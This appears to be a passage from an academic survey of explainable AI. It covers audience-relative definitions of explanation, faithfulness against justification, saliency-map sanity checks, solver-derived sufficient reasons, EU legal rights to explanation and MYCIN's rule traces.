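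Twenty of the 64 neurons received a label that passed this test. Nineteen of these neurons also passed a statistical test of whether they responded more strongly to images of their concept than to other images. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to suggest labels instead, 25 neurons passed both tests, but many of them shared broad labels such as "living room". The researchers preferred concept induction because its labels were more varied and people can follow how it arrives at them.

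A neuron can pass the 80 per cent test and still respond to images that don't contain its concept. The neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a major road) was active for 96 per cent of images of central reservations and 85 per cent of the other images. Someone who saw that it was active would learn very little about whether the image contained one.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different image collection and type of network. Of 64 neurons, 32 passed the 80 per cent test, and 29 of those also passed the statistical test. The method therefore works beyond the original network, although half of the neurons had no accepted label. Six of the successful neurons shared the label "snowy mountain".

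These experiments avoid one weakness of the 2017 design, because the labels come from measurements of the network. But labelling a neuron doesn't explain the decision, because the label doesn't show how much the neuron affected the classification or how it combined with the others. A user who receives a list of active neurons with their labels has to work that out herself, so by Doran's definitions she is using a comprehensible system.

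Labels may also fail to show when a network relies on the wrong part of an image. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi studied networks that could classify agricultural images from small patches, many of them mostly background. They used concept induction to link neurons to visual properties such as edges and texture, and confirmed 27.4 per cent of the 48,013 links they tested. The share of confirmed links didn't rise with the networks' reliance on background. It was highest for the sugarcane image collection, where reliance was moderate, and lowest for cassava, where reliance was high. A developer who can describe many of a network's neurons therefore might still not notice that the network is ignoring the crop.

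Removing a concept is a more direct way to test whether a network relies on it. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) mask concepts in a network and also learn a separate, readable model of how the concepts relate to each other. Their system can explain that an image shows a teapot and not a vase because the object has a handle and a spout, with the spout to the right of the handle. This is much closer to the line of reasoning Doran and colleagues wanted. Masking can provide evidence that the network uses the spout, but the relation between spout and handle comes from the separate model, which may not work the way the network does.

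## What changes when the definition names an audience?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues began with the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons that "someone" gives to make "something" clear or simple to follow. They replaced "someone" with a model and "something" with the model's functioning. They also noticed that people need different details and reasons, and that what is clear to one person may not be clear to another. They therefore defined an explainable AI system as one that, "given an audience", offers details or reasons that make its functioning "clear or easy to understand".

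Under this definition, a system can be explainable to one person and not to another. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues apply this even to linear regression, one of the simplest models in use. They think people without training may need a post-hoc explanation, such as a chart, in addition to the weights, which a statistician can read. Doran and colleagues also knew that users differ, but saw this as a danger the system should remove.

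### What the definition leaves out

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticised Gunning's wording because it mentioned only understanding and trust. Other researchers wanted explainable models for many other purposes, and different people cared about different ones. These are some of the purposes they found in the literature:

| Purpose | What people want from the explanation | Who mainly wants it |
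|---|---|---|
| Causality | Clues about what causes what | Subject experts, managers, regulators |
| Transferability | A sense of where else the model would work | Subject experts, data scientists |
| Fairness | Signs that the model treats some people unfairly | People affected by decisions, regulators |
| Privacy awareness | Knowledge of what the model has stored about people | People affected by decisions, regulators |

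This list is useful, but their own definition mentions none of these purposes. They had rejected a simpler wording, in which an explainable AI is one that produces explanations of its functioning, partly because it left out the purpose. Their final wording leaves out the purpose too. They say only that the definition includes the implicit assumption that clarity will serve different purposes in different applications.

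They also call interpretability passive and explainability active. A model is interpretable to the extent that it makes sense to a human observer as it stands. It is explainable if it takes some action to clarify its internal functions. For example, a bank's scoring table is interpretable even if the bank never shows it to anyone, while software that prints the reasons for each refusal is explainable.

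This distinction is less clear in practice. Most post-hoc methods are separate programs that engineers run on a model, so the model doesn't do anything new. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count these methods as explainability, so "active" has to include the work of other programs and people. A readable model can also mislead its readers. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) cites research by Bell and colleagues in which diagrams of decision trees misled people without technical expertise into believing that the first feature in the tree was the most important.

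### Measuring explainability without an audience

Between the first and final versions of their definition, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make a remark that conflicts with both. They think that whether a person has understood something is hard to measure objectively, but that the extent to which a model's internals can be explained "could be tackled objectively". They write that any means of reducing the model's complexity or simplifying its outputs should count as explainable AI, and that the size of the reduction corresponds to how explainable the resulting model is. One possible measure is the number of parameters removed.

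This test doesn't involve an audience. If an engineer cuts a network from 2 million parameters to 1 million, she has halved its size, but still nobody can follow it. Simpler outputs can even make matters worse. If a bank's software prints "refused: 3 points, 5 needed" and a programmer shortens the message to "refused", the applicant learns less.

The claim that the size of the reduction corresponds to how explainable the model is conflicts with a more generous reading, in which simplification is a good way to look for explanations and the audience determines which attempts succeed. That reading would be reasonable, because people often find smaller models easier to follow. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues admit that the gain from simplification may be hard to quantify, especially when the explanation is a picture or a text. Still, counting parameters is much easier than recruiting people for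 an experiment, so developers will be tempted to report the count.

### Why is that car red?

In 2018, Besold and Uckelman's *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* had given a fuller account of why the audience matters. They argue against philosophers who treat explanation as a relation between things in the world that holds whether or not anyone knows about it. One of their counterexamples comes from mathematics. The Axiom of Choice and Zorn's lemma are equivalent, so mathematicians can prove each from the other. Besold and Uckelman say that which one explains the other depends partly on which a person learned first.

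Their main example is the question "Why is that car red?" They give five possible answers and, for each, a situation in which it would be an explanation.

| Answer | Situation |
|---|---|
| It reflects light with a wavelength of about 625 to 740 nanometres | A physics class is watching cars drive past |
| Someone painted it red | Police are looking for a blue car, and the car with the right number plate turns out to be red |
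| No one painted it blue | A workshop has an order to turn red cars blue |
| Red is its owner's favourite colour | A dealer is selling a red version of a model that is usually blue |
| The dealer only had red cars | Friends are discussing the new car of someone who usually prefers other colours |

The answer about wavelengths is true in all five situations, but it wouldn't help the police.

Besold and Uckelman set three conditions for a reason to count as an explanation. It must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable the person receiving it to act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true. They don't require strict truth because scientists have learned a great deal from theories that turned out to be wrong, such as early models of the atom.

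Some true answers fail these conditions. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because the algorithm returned a "no", it has given her a reason but usually not an explanation. Besold and Uckelman compare this to telling a child that she can't have more sweets "because I said so".

For AI systems, this account requires an explanation to communicate effectively, be accurate enough, be truthful enough, and leave the user feeling that she has found what she was looking for. The last requirement is doubtful, since empty explanations satisfied people just as well in the Social Security experiment. It would also disqualify a true and useful explanation if the applicant was suspicious of the bank and wanted to know more.

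Michie proposed an older and more demanding standard in 1988. He said the strongest kind of machine learning system should make its users understand what it has learned, and that the users and system should then perform better together than a user who had only studied the training data. Evaluators could test this by measuring performance, without asking users how satisfied they felt.

### Can one explanation work for everyone?

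Besold and Uckelman conclude that nobody can determine for another person whether something is an explanation to her. Designers therefore cannot guarantee that a single answer from a system will explain its decision to everyone.

This is awkward for Doran, Schulz and Besold's proposal that the system should print a finished line of reasoning, especially since Besold co-wrote both papers. Suppose a system deduces that an image shows a factory because it contains a lathe. Every user gets the same text, but it won't explain much to someone who doesn't know what a lathe is. Besold and Uckelman repeat the demand for a line of reasoning without discussing this conflict.

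One way to reconcile the two papers is to let the system adapt its reasoning to each user. Different users would then receive different explanations, which is close to what Doran and colleagues feared. However, they were worried that users would have to guess how some words or images related to a decision, and that their guesses might contradict each other. A system can explain the same decision to a doctor and a patient in different detail and vocabulary while still giving both a consistent account of what produced it.

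Sokol and Flach define explainability as insights that lead to understanding, and they allow either the explainer or the recipient to reason from those insights. Someone who knows how decision trees work can trace a decision through a small one herself. If the tree is too big for her, a program can search it for a similar case with a different outcome and show her what made the difference. Either way, Sokol and Flach want evaluators to test whether she understands, much as teachers test their pupils.

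### Definitions with blanks to fill in

Software engineers need requirements that they can check, and "the system must be explainable" is too vague. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines and found that definitions disagreed about what to explain, who should explain it, to whom, and in what circumstances. They discussed these differences in a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists, and settled on a definition that leaves the answers blank. Slightly simplified, it reads:

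A system is explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A in a context C, if and only if an explainer gives A information that enables A to understand X in C.

An example in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) shows how to fill in the blanks. A car's navigation system tells the driver to leave the motorway and rejoin it at the next opportunity. The driver doesn't know why, but the system has received a message about an accident on the section of motorway this avoids. The contexts in this table are invented.

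| Part of the definition | Explaining to a driver | Explaining to an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| System | Navigation system | Navigation system |
| Aspect | Why the route leaves the motorway | Why the route leaves the motorway |
| Explainer | Navigation system | Navigation system |
| Addressee | Average driver | Engineer |
| Context | Driving, with a few seconds to look | Checking for faults in a workshop |
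| Information given | A symbol on the map where the accident happened | The log of traffic messages |

The log contains everything the driver needs to know, but Bohlender and Köhl think it is too long and technical to explain the route to her.

Explanations can come from something other than the system itself. Bohlender and Köhl accept manuals and human experts as sources, and call a system self-explainable if it produces the explanations without them. Every system that Doran and colleagues call truly explainable would have to be self-explainable. For Chazette and colleagues, a system that gives no explanations would still be explainable if an employee of the company could make customers understand it.

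Almost any system is explainable to someone in some respect, so developers who don't specify the audience and the respect have claimed very little. They may also need to specify more than these two things. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four definitions that name an audience and added the goal of the explanation. They also separated the system that explains from the system it explains, because the two may operate in different contexts. In their example, a man gives up on a smart coffee machine after several failed attempts to order, and later gets a notification on his smart home app. By then he may have different questions than he had at the machine.

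Leue and colleagues also propose adding correctness to the definition. This would fill a gap, because the current definition doesn't explicitly require the explainer's information to be true. Chazette and colleagues might reply that nobody can understand a system by believing falsehoods about it, but then evaluators would need to check whether people's beliefs about the system are correct.

Chazette and colleagues see the reference to understanding as an advantage, because researchers can measure it with questionnaires or usability tests. A questionnaire that tests what people know can do this, but one that asks how well they think they understand would measure something else. Bohlender and Köhl say that it isn't enough for people to think they understand, and suggest looking at what an explanation enables them to do, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug. But an engineer could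 pass that test without understanding the bug if someone gave her the fix. Researchers who agree that the audience matters still measure many different things. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies and sorted their measures into six dimensions.

*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) defines explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining". It distinguishes this potential from the act of explaining, which, in most modern philosophical theories, depends on people and their purposes. A developer could then check whether a system provides the information that explanations need before testing whether a particular audience understands them. If part of explainability can be measured without people, this potential is a more promising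 candidate than the number of parameters.

### Measuring how much an explanation helps

These definitions cover whether an explanation works for someone, but not how well it works. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) proposes a way to measure that. It presents a general theory of how people explain things to each other, not one specific to AI.

In their opening example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. Bob can infer that it was sunny there and that she spent time outside. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, or if he already knew about her trip, the reply will leave him wondering.

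In their model, the listener starts with a set of situations that might be true and a probability for each. When he hears "because" followed by a reason, he rules out the situations in which that reason wasn't a cause. He can also ask himself why the speaker chose that reason over others. He then decides what to do, and the value of the explanation depends on whether it led him to a better decision:

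Goodness(m) = Σₐ π(a | m) R(a) − Σₐ π₀(a) R(a)

m is the explanation and a is an action the listener could take. π(a | m) is the probability that he takes that action after hearing the explanation, and π₀(a) is the probability that he takes it without one. R(a) is how well the action turns out in his actual situation. The first sum is therefore the result he can expect with the explanation, and the second is the result he can expect without it. A negative score means he would have been better off without the explanation.

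In another of their examples, a thatched house catches fire during a drought. Bob also has a thatched roof and is wondering whether to replace it. He thinks that there are four equally likely rules for when a house like this catches fire:

- when its roof is thatched
- when there is a drought
- when both are true
- when at least one is true

Suppose a new roof would cost Bob 8. Keeping the old one would cost him 10 if thatch contributes to fires, and nothing if it doesn't. Thatch contributes to fires under three of the four rules, so the expected cost of keeping the roof is 7.5. That is less than 8, so without an explanation he would keep it.

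Now suppose the fire really did require both thatch and drought. If Alice tells Bob that the house caught fire because of its thatched roof, he will replace his own and pay 8 instead of 10, so her explanation has a goodness of 2. If she says it was because of the drought, he will keep his roof, and the goodness is 0. Both explanations are true, but only the first helps Bob. A fire service deciding whether to ban barbecues in dry weather might find the drought explanation more useful.

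This formula would be difficult to apply to a bank's letter because an evaluator would need to know what the applicant already believes, what she could do next, and how much each option is worth to her. For cases where the speaker doesn't know what the listener needs to decide, Harding and colleagues use a substitute in which the listener scores points by choosing a factor that would change the outcome. Their examples also assume that the speaker knows the real causes and only wants to help. A bank that wants to protect its scoring method or avoid a complaint may be less helpful.

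### Could anything count as an explanation?

If explanations depend on their audience, it may seem that anything could explain a decision to someone. For example, an applicant who believes in astrology might feel that Saturn's position explains why the bank refused her loan.

Besold and Uckelman respond to this objection with traditional stories about thunder, in which Zeus throws a thunderbolt, Thor bangs his hammer or Leigong beats his drum. These stories may answer a believer's question and even suggest something to do, such as making a sacrifice. But Besold and Uckelman say they aren't very good explanations because they are far from the truth. This reply doesn't quite fit their own account, in which a reason has to be approximately true to count as an explanation. By that standard, the stories aren't poor explanations but no explanations at all. Besold and Uckelman also don't say how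 much truth is required, although their reply depends on it.

Bohlender and Köhl have a stronger reply. They require an explanation to carry real information about the thing it explains, which separates faithful explanations from made-up stories. It must also produce understanding in any representative member of the audience, meaning someone with the group's typical knowledge and abilities. One person's feeling that Saturn explains why the bank refused her is therefore not enough, and Saturn can't explain the decision to anyone because it had no effect on the bank's software.

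A drawback of using representative members, however, is that someone has to decide who is typical. If a navigation system explains its route out loud, a deaf driver won't receive the explanation. Whether it still counts as an explanation for drivers depends on whether the group's description includes being able to hear.

Harding and colleagues require every "because" in an explanation to refer to an actual cause. They borrow an example about a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Someone who knew very little about biology might be less surprised by this outcome after hearing about the pills, but the pills didn't cause it. In this theory, the listener's knowledge and goals affect which causes are worth mentioning, but not whether something is a cause.

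These replies show that an explanation can depend on its audience without being whatever the audience likes. But they don't do much to support the definition from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which doesn't require the details or reasons to be true. Elsewhere in the paper, they associate explainability with an accurate proxy of the decision maker, but they leave accuracy out of the final definition.

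Even if explanations have to be true, a company can still choose an audience that suits it. A lender could design explanations for its own engineers, show that the engineers understand them, and truthfully call its system explainable, even though its applicants might not understand them. To prevent this, someone other than the lender has to choose the audience.

### When the law chooses the audience

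In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision (case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to such decisions a right to this information. In this case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

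The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise, easy to access and intelligible to the customer. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

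The ruling is close to Besold and Uckelman's account. The court linked the right to an explanation to people's ability to challenge automated decisions, so the explanation has to help them act. It also has to be true, because a credit agency must describe the principles it actually applied, even if invented ones would be more convincing. An agency that published its full formula might have an interpretable system by Doran and colleagues' definition, but it wouldn't have met its duty to the customer.

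The ruling also requires companies to give some information to a different audience. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer can see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. A person can ask for an explanation if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must clearly explain its main elements and the system's role in it. The right isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it could apply when a loan officer makes the final choice. It applies only where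 other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 covers only systems in that group, so people may be unable to rely on it before then.

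## Must an explanation describe how the model reached its decision?

The EU's Court of Justice requires a credit agency to describe the principles it actually applied to a customer's data. Researchers disagree about whether every explanation of a model has to be faithful in this way. Some accept a justification that shows the decision was reasonable. Others say that reasons the model never used can't explain its decision, however sensible they are.

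### The case for justification

Biran and Cotton drew this distinction in a 2017 survey of explanation and justification in machine learning. Sometimes people need a justification. Biran and McKeown designed theirs for people such as loan officers, who have to decide whether to act on a prediction and must be able to defend their trust in it.

People affected by a decision may want a justification too. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant her income is below its threshold. This describes how the bank decided, but she may still wonder whether the threshold is fair. To answer that, the bank has to defend its lending policy, perhaps by saying that the threshold protects customers from repayments they can't afford.

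Tajouri and colleagues found a similar gap in Parcoursup, France's university admissions platform, where applicants file about 23,000 appeals a year with the regional authorities. The platform's help for users focuses on how the algorithm works, but rejected applicants want to know why their good marks didn't earn them a place, which even a complete account of the algorithm might not tell them.

Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also want organisations to give people justifications, meaning the norms and values that guide a system's use. They distinguish these from generated texts that merely rationalise a single decision. A bank can truthfully say that it penalises arrears to limit its losses, and also tell the applicant how many points she lost for her arrears. The justification is a problem only when the bank offers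 it in place of the real reasons.

This can happen easily. In another example from Tajouri and colleagues, a company's software rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires local people to support the local economy, but it may be using addresses to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. The bank could defend its postcode list in much the same way. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what the software did, and a respectable reason for doing it may only mislead her.

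### The case for faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that even an explanation that improves people's decisions may be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. When the output is right, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would find the meaningful words more convincing, so they would accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. Yet the highlights would not show which words the model had relied on.

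This system might do very well on DARPA's test of appropriate trust, and a reliable warning is valuable wherever it comes from. But the highlighted words wouldn't show a developer why the model made mistakes. The success of Biran and McKeown's justifications also isn't evidence that they were faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparing an explanation with the words or image regions that people think are important, because these show what the model *should* have used. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since the aim of convincing people differs from a user's aim of knowing when the system is wrong.

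It is harder to say what faithfulness is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers' tests relied on three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing:

- Two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions.
- A model reasons similarly about similar inputs if and only if it makes similar decisions about them.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

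All three assumptions are doubtful. The one about two models, for instance, implies that the bank's table reaches its decisions in the same way as the table with 3, 2, 3 and 3 points and a pass mark of 8.

Most explanations simplify, so a determined critic can usually find an input for which an explanation method is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or range of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view, but adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, because otherwise almost any explanation could pass.

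### Can an approximation be an explanation?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote Guidotti and colleagues, who require an explanation to be an interface between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans.

These requirements tend to conflict. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that the most faithful explanation of a neural network is a complete description of it, which nobody could follow. They cite Søgaard, who treats the choice of an explanation as a minimisation problem. In simplified notation, the aim is to minimise:

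a × (difference between explanation and model) + b × (size of explanation)

The weights a and b depend on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for an error will care more about accuracy, while a user who only has to decide whether to rely on a prediction will usually want a shorter explanation.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects this compromise. She says that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a simpler model cannot match the original perfectly. If an explanation model is right 90 per cent of the time, a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't fully trust any of them.

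The bank's table shows how this could happen. Suppose someone explains its decisions with the rule "the bank refuses people in arrears". The bank refuses people in arrears for seven of the eight possible combinations of income, job and postcode. The exception is someone with a high income, a steady job and a listed postcode. The rule also correctly predicts our applicant's refusal, but gives the wrong reason for it.

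Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that approximated the tool's scores. Rudin argues that ProPublica shouldn't have concluded that COMPAS relied on the same features, since two models can make almost identical predictions from different information. She wants organisations to use interpretable models for important decisions instead. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious about this remedy, and say that researchers must test the claim that a model is inherently interpretable as they would test any other explanation.

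*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* develops Rudin's objection into a near-paradox. If a readable proxy were completely faithful to a black box, the original model would be interpretable and wouldn't need a proxy. The proxy must therefore be unfaithful, or its faithfulness must be unknown. This is a good argument against treating a simple model as a full substitute for a complicated one, but it doesn't show that every explanation of a single decision is false. For example, the auditor's report that the applicant would have got her loan with a different postcode is accurate, though incomplete.

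In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends approximations even when they contain falsehoods. Scientists deliberately use idealisations, which are simplified and partly false descriptions. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, yet it helps people understand why a heated gas expands. Fleisher argues that a simplified model of a black box can help people understand it in the same way, even if the model lacks perfect fidelity and calculates its outputs differently.

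But some idealisations mislead. In *SIDEs* (2024), Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and those from farms as spreading much further. The 5-kilometre limit saved computing time, but it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it. The rule about arrears has a similar fault. It might be enough for a manager who wants a rough idea of whom the bank refuses, but it would be useless to a regulator investigating the postcode list.

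Fleisher's reply therefore counters the claim that approximations can't explain anything, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether a particular approximation is acceptable. To decide that, someone has to compare the approximation with the model and find out what it distorts.

### Pictures that ignored the model

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depended on the model at all. Their experiment showed that people can be badly misled if they judge explanations by their appearance.

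"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. At each stage, it compared new saliency maps with the originals. Randomising the parameters destroys what a network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning ought to change.

In a separate test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the shuffled labels with over 95 per cent accuracy, but did no better than chance on new images. Again, a faithful map for one of these networks should have looked different from one for a properly trained network.

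Some methods passed. Maps based on gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, changed substantially, as did maps from a method called Grad-CAM. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps changed somewhat when the researchers trained the network on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

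For two other methods, the answer depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. But the maps also show whether each pixel counted for or against the output. This information became unrelated to the original almost immediately, which someone looking only at the pictures could easily have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any trained model, and found them very similar. An edge detector would outline a bird in a photo, yet people find a map with the same outline convincing because they assume that the network must have looked at the bird.

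### Testing the tests

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing these checks necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful. Failing them is also less conclusive than it seemed in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the randomisation test, but leaves out one common similarity measure because Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that such scores can stay deceptively high. This happens because some of the image's structure survives even when the parameters are random.

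Another common test is to hide the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and see how quickly the model's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall fast. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried this on a classifier of breast MRI scans and found that the results depended on how they hid the patches. This table shows the scores for one method, HiResCAM, and for patches hidden in random order. Lower scores mean confidence fell faster.

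| How the researchers hid the patches | HiResCAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced them with black | 0.358 | 0.355 |
| Excluded them from the network's calculations | 0.417 | 0.512 |

HiResCAM did no better than chance with black patches, but clearly better when the network ignored the patches altogether. Poolpol and colleagues prefer the second test because the black patches were unlike anything in the scans and probably disrupted the network themselves. They studied only one task, and the classifier was right just 57 per cent of the time, but the experiment shows that a single faithfulness score can mean very little without details of the test.

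Evaluators still use human judgements as a standard. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared saliency maps for 11 models with image regions that people had marked as relevant. Larger models' maps mostly didn't match these regions any better, and some models predicted well even though their maps hardly matched. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this comparison measures plausibility. If a model diagnosed patients from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map would highlight the label and score poorly.

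Schuster and Boge think the underlying difficulty is the lack of a known correct explanation to compare with. They suggest checking first whether a method gives consistent explanations in related cases, and then whether different methods agree. These checks would expose some bad explanations, but Schuster and Boge acknowledge that all the methods could agree on a wrong one.

### Calculating an explanation

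The strictest approach is to derive the explanation from the model's own mathematics and prove that it is correct. Researchers including Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev do this with solvers, programs that determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical or numerical conditions. Unlike Doran's reasoning engine, these solvers work from the model itself.

One thing they can find is a minimal sufficient reason. Let κ be the model, v the applicant's values, and S a set of features. S is sufficient for the decision if:

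for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A set of features S is a sufficient reason for a decision if fixing the applicant's values for those features guarantees the decision. S is minimal if removing any feature from it would break this guarantee. A decision can have several minimal sufficient reasons, and some may contain more features than others.

For the loan, a solver can start with all four of the applicant's values and try to release them one at a time. After each release, it looks for an applicant who shares the remaining values but scores at least 5. If there is one, the refusal is no longer guaranteed, so the solver puts the value back.

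| Value released | Values still fixed | Highest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Steady job, arrears, unlisted postcode | 3 | Leave it out |
| Steady job | Arrears, unlisted postcode | 3 | Leave it out |
| Arrears | Unlisted postcode | 5 | Put it back |
| Unlisted postcode | Arrears | 5 | Put it back |

The arrears and the unlisted postcode are left, and in this case they form the only minimal sufficient reason.

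This result is exact, unlike the rule about arrears. It holds for every possible applicant with those two values, so Rudin's objection to approximate explanations doesn't apply. The explanation must also include the postcode, even if the bank's experts find it embarrassing. But the guarantee covers only the model and inputs that the solver receives. If the bank recorded someone else's arrears under the applicant's name, the explanation would still be correct about the model.

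The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The procedure needs only one question per feature, and for a scorecard, answering each question takes a simple sum. For a neural network, answering even one can be extremely hard. Fifty yes-no features allow more than a million billion possible inputs. Solvers don't have to check them one by one, but for common types of neural network the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The procedure is far from practical for large language models. A developer could test a sample of inputs instead, but would lose the guarantee that made the approach attractive.

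### Correct, but not necessarily helpful

A minimal sufficient reason may still leave the applicant confused. If the bank tells her that her arrears and postcode together guaranteed the refusal, she could easily conclude that she has to change both, when clearing her arrears would be enough. She also won't learn why the bank considers her postcode. The problem is worse with images, where the reason might consist of thousands of scattered pixels that mean nothing to anyone.

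This kind of explanation may not describe how the model reached its decision, either. The table with 3, 2, 3 and 3 points has the same minimal sufficient reasons as the bank's. The explanation proves which inputs settle the outcome, but doesn't show the calculation in between.

A decision can also have several correct explanations. Another applicant might have a steady job but a low income, arrears and an unlisted postcode. Any two of these three problems guarantee a refusal, so the refusal has three minimal sufficient reasons. The bank could tell him about his income and arrears without mentioning his postcode, and a solver would confirm that the explanation was correct.

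## Do systems that report their own reasoning explain their decisions?

Some systems report the steps that lead to their decisions. Expert systems in the 1970s printed the rules they had applied, and a language model's chain of thought also appears to show the steps that lead to its answer.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN was an expert system that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules and worked backwards from its goals. To identify the bacterium behind an infection, for example, it looked for rules whose conclusions named a bacterium and checked whether their conditions held. Checking a condition could involve more rules or a question to the doctor.

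One rule dealt with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Slightly simplified, it read:

If the patient has bacterial meningitis, is over 17, and is an alcoholic, and the only evidence is circumstantial, then there is some evidence for two particular species of bacteria.

Suppose MYCIN had established the first three conditions of a rule and asked the doctor whether the patient was an alcoholic. Instead of answering, she could type WHY. The program would then print the rule in English, separating the conditions it had already established from the one it was asking about. If she typed WHY again, it would show what it needed the rule for, such as identifying the bacterium in order to choose a drug.

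HOW worked in the other direction. The doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and the program would print the rules that supported that conclusion. She could then ask how it had established any of the conditions in those rules, and continue until she reached facts that someone had typed in.

Both commands took their answers from the reasoning trace, so the answers were faithful. The reply to HOW would not include a rule that had played no part in the conclusion. By 1990, almost all commercial kits for building expert systems offered explanations of this kind. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected experts and non-experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions.

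### What the traces left out

Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay in 1975, the year he joined the MYCIN project, about a simple rule that was surprisingly hard to understand. The rule stopped MYCIN from recommending the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under seven. Tetracycline can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule didn't mention teeth because MYCIN could apply it without that information. A doctor who asked for an explanation would learn that the patient's age ruled out the drug, but not what harm the drug might do. The explanation therefore wouldn't help her decide whether to make an exception for a child who might die without it.

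Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, a report that he published as a journal article in 1983, described three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules didn't state:

- Support is the set of facts that make a rule reasonable, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth.
- Strategy is the plan behind the order in which the program considers things. The meningitis rule checks the patient's age before asking about alcoholism, so that MYCIN won't ask whether a small child is an alcoholic. The trace shows age as just another condition.
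- Structure is the way medical concepts relate to each other, such as which infections are types of meningitis.

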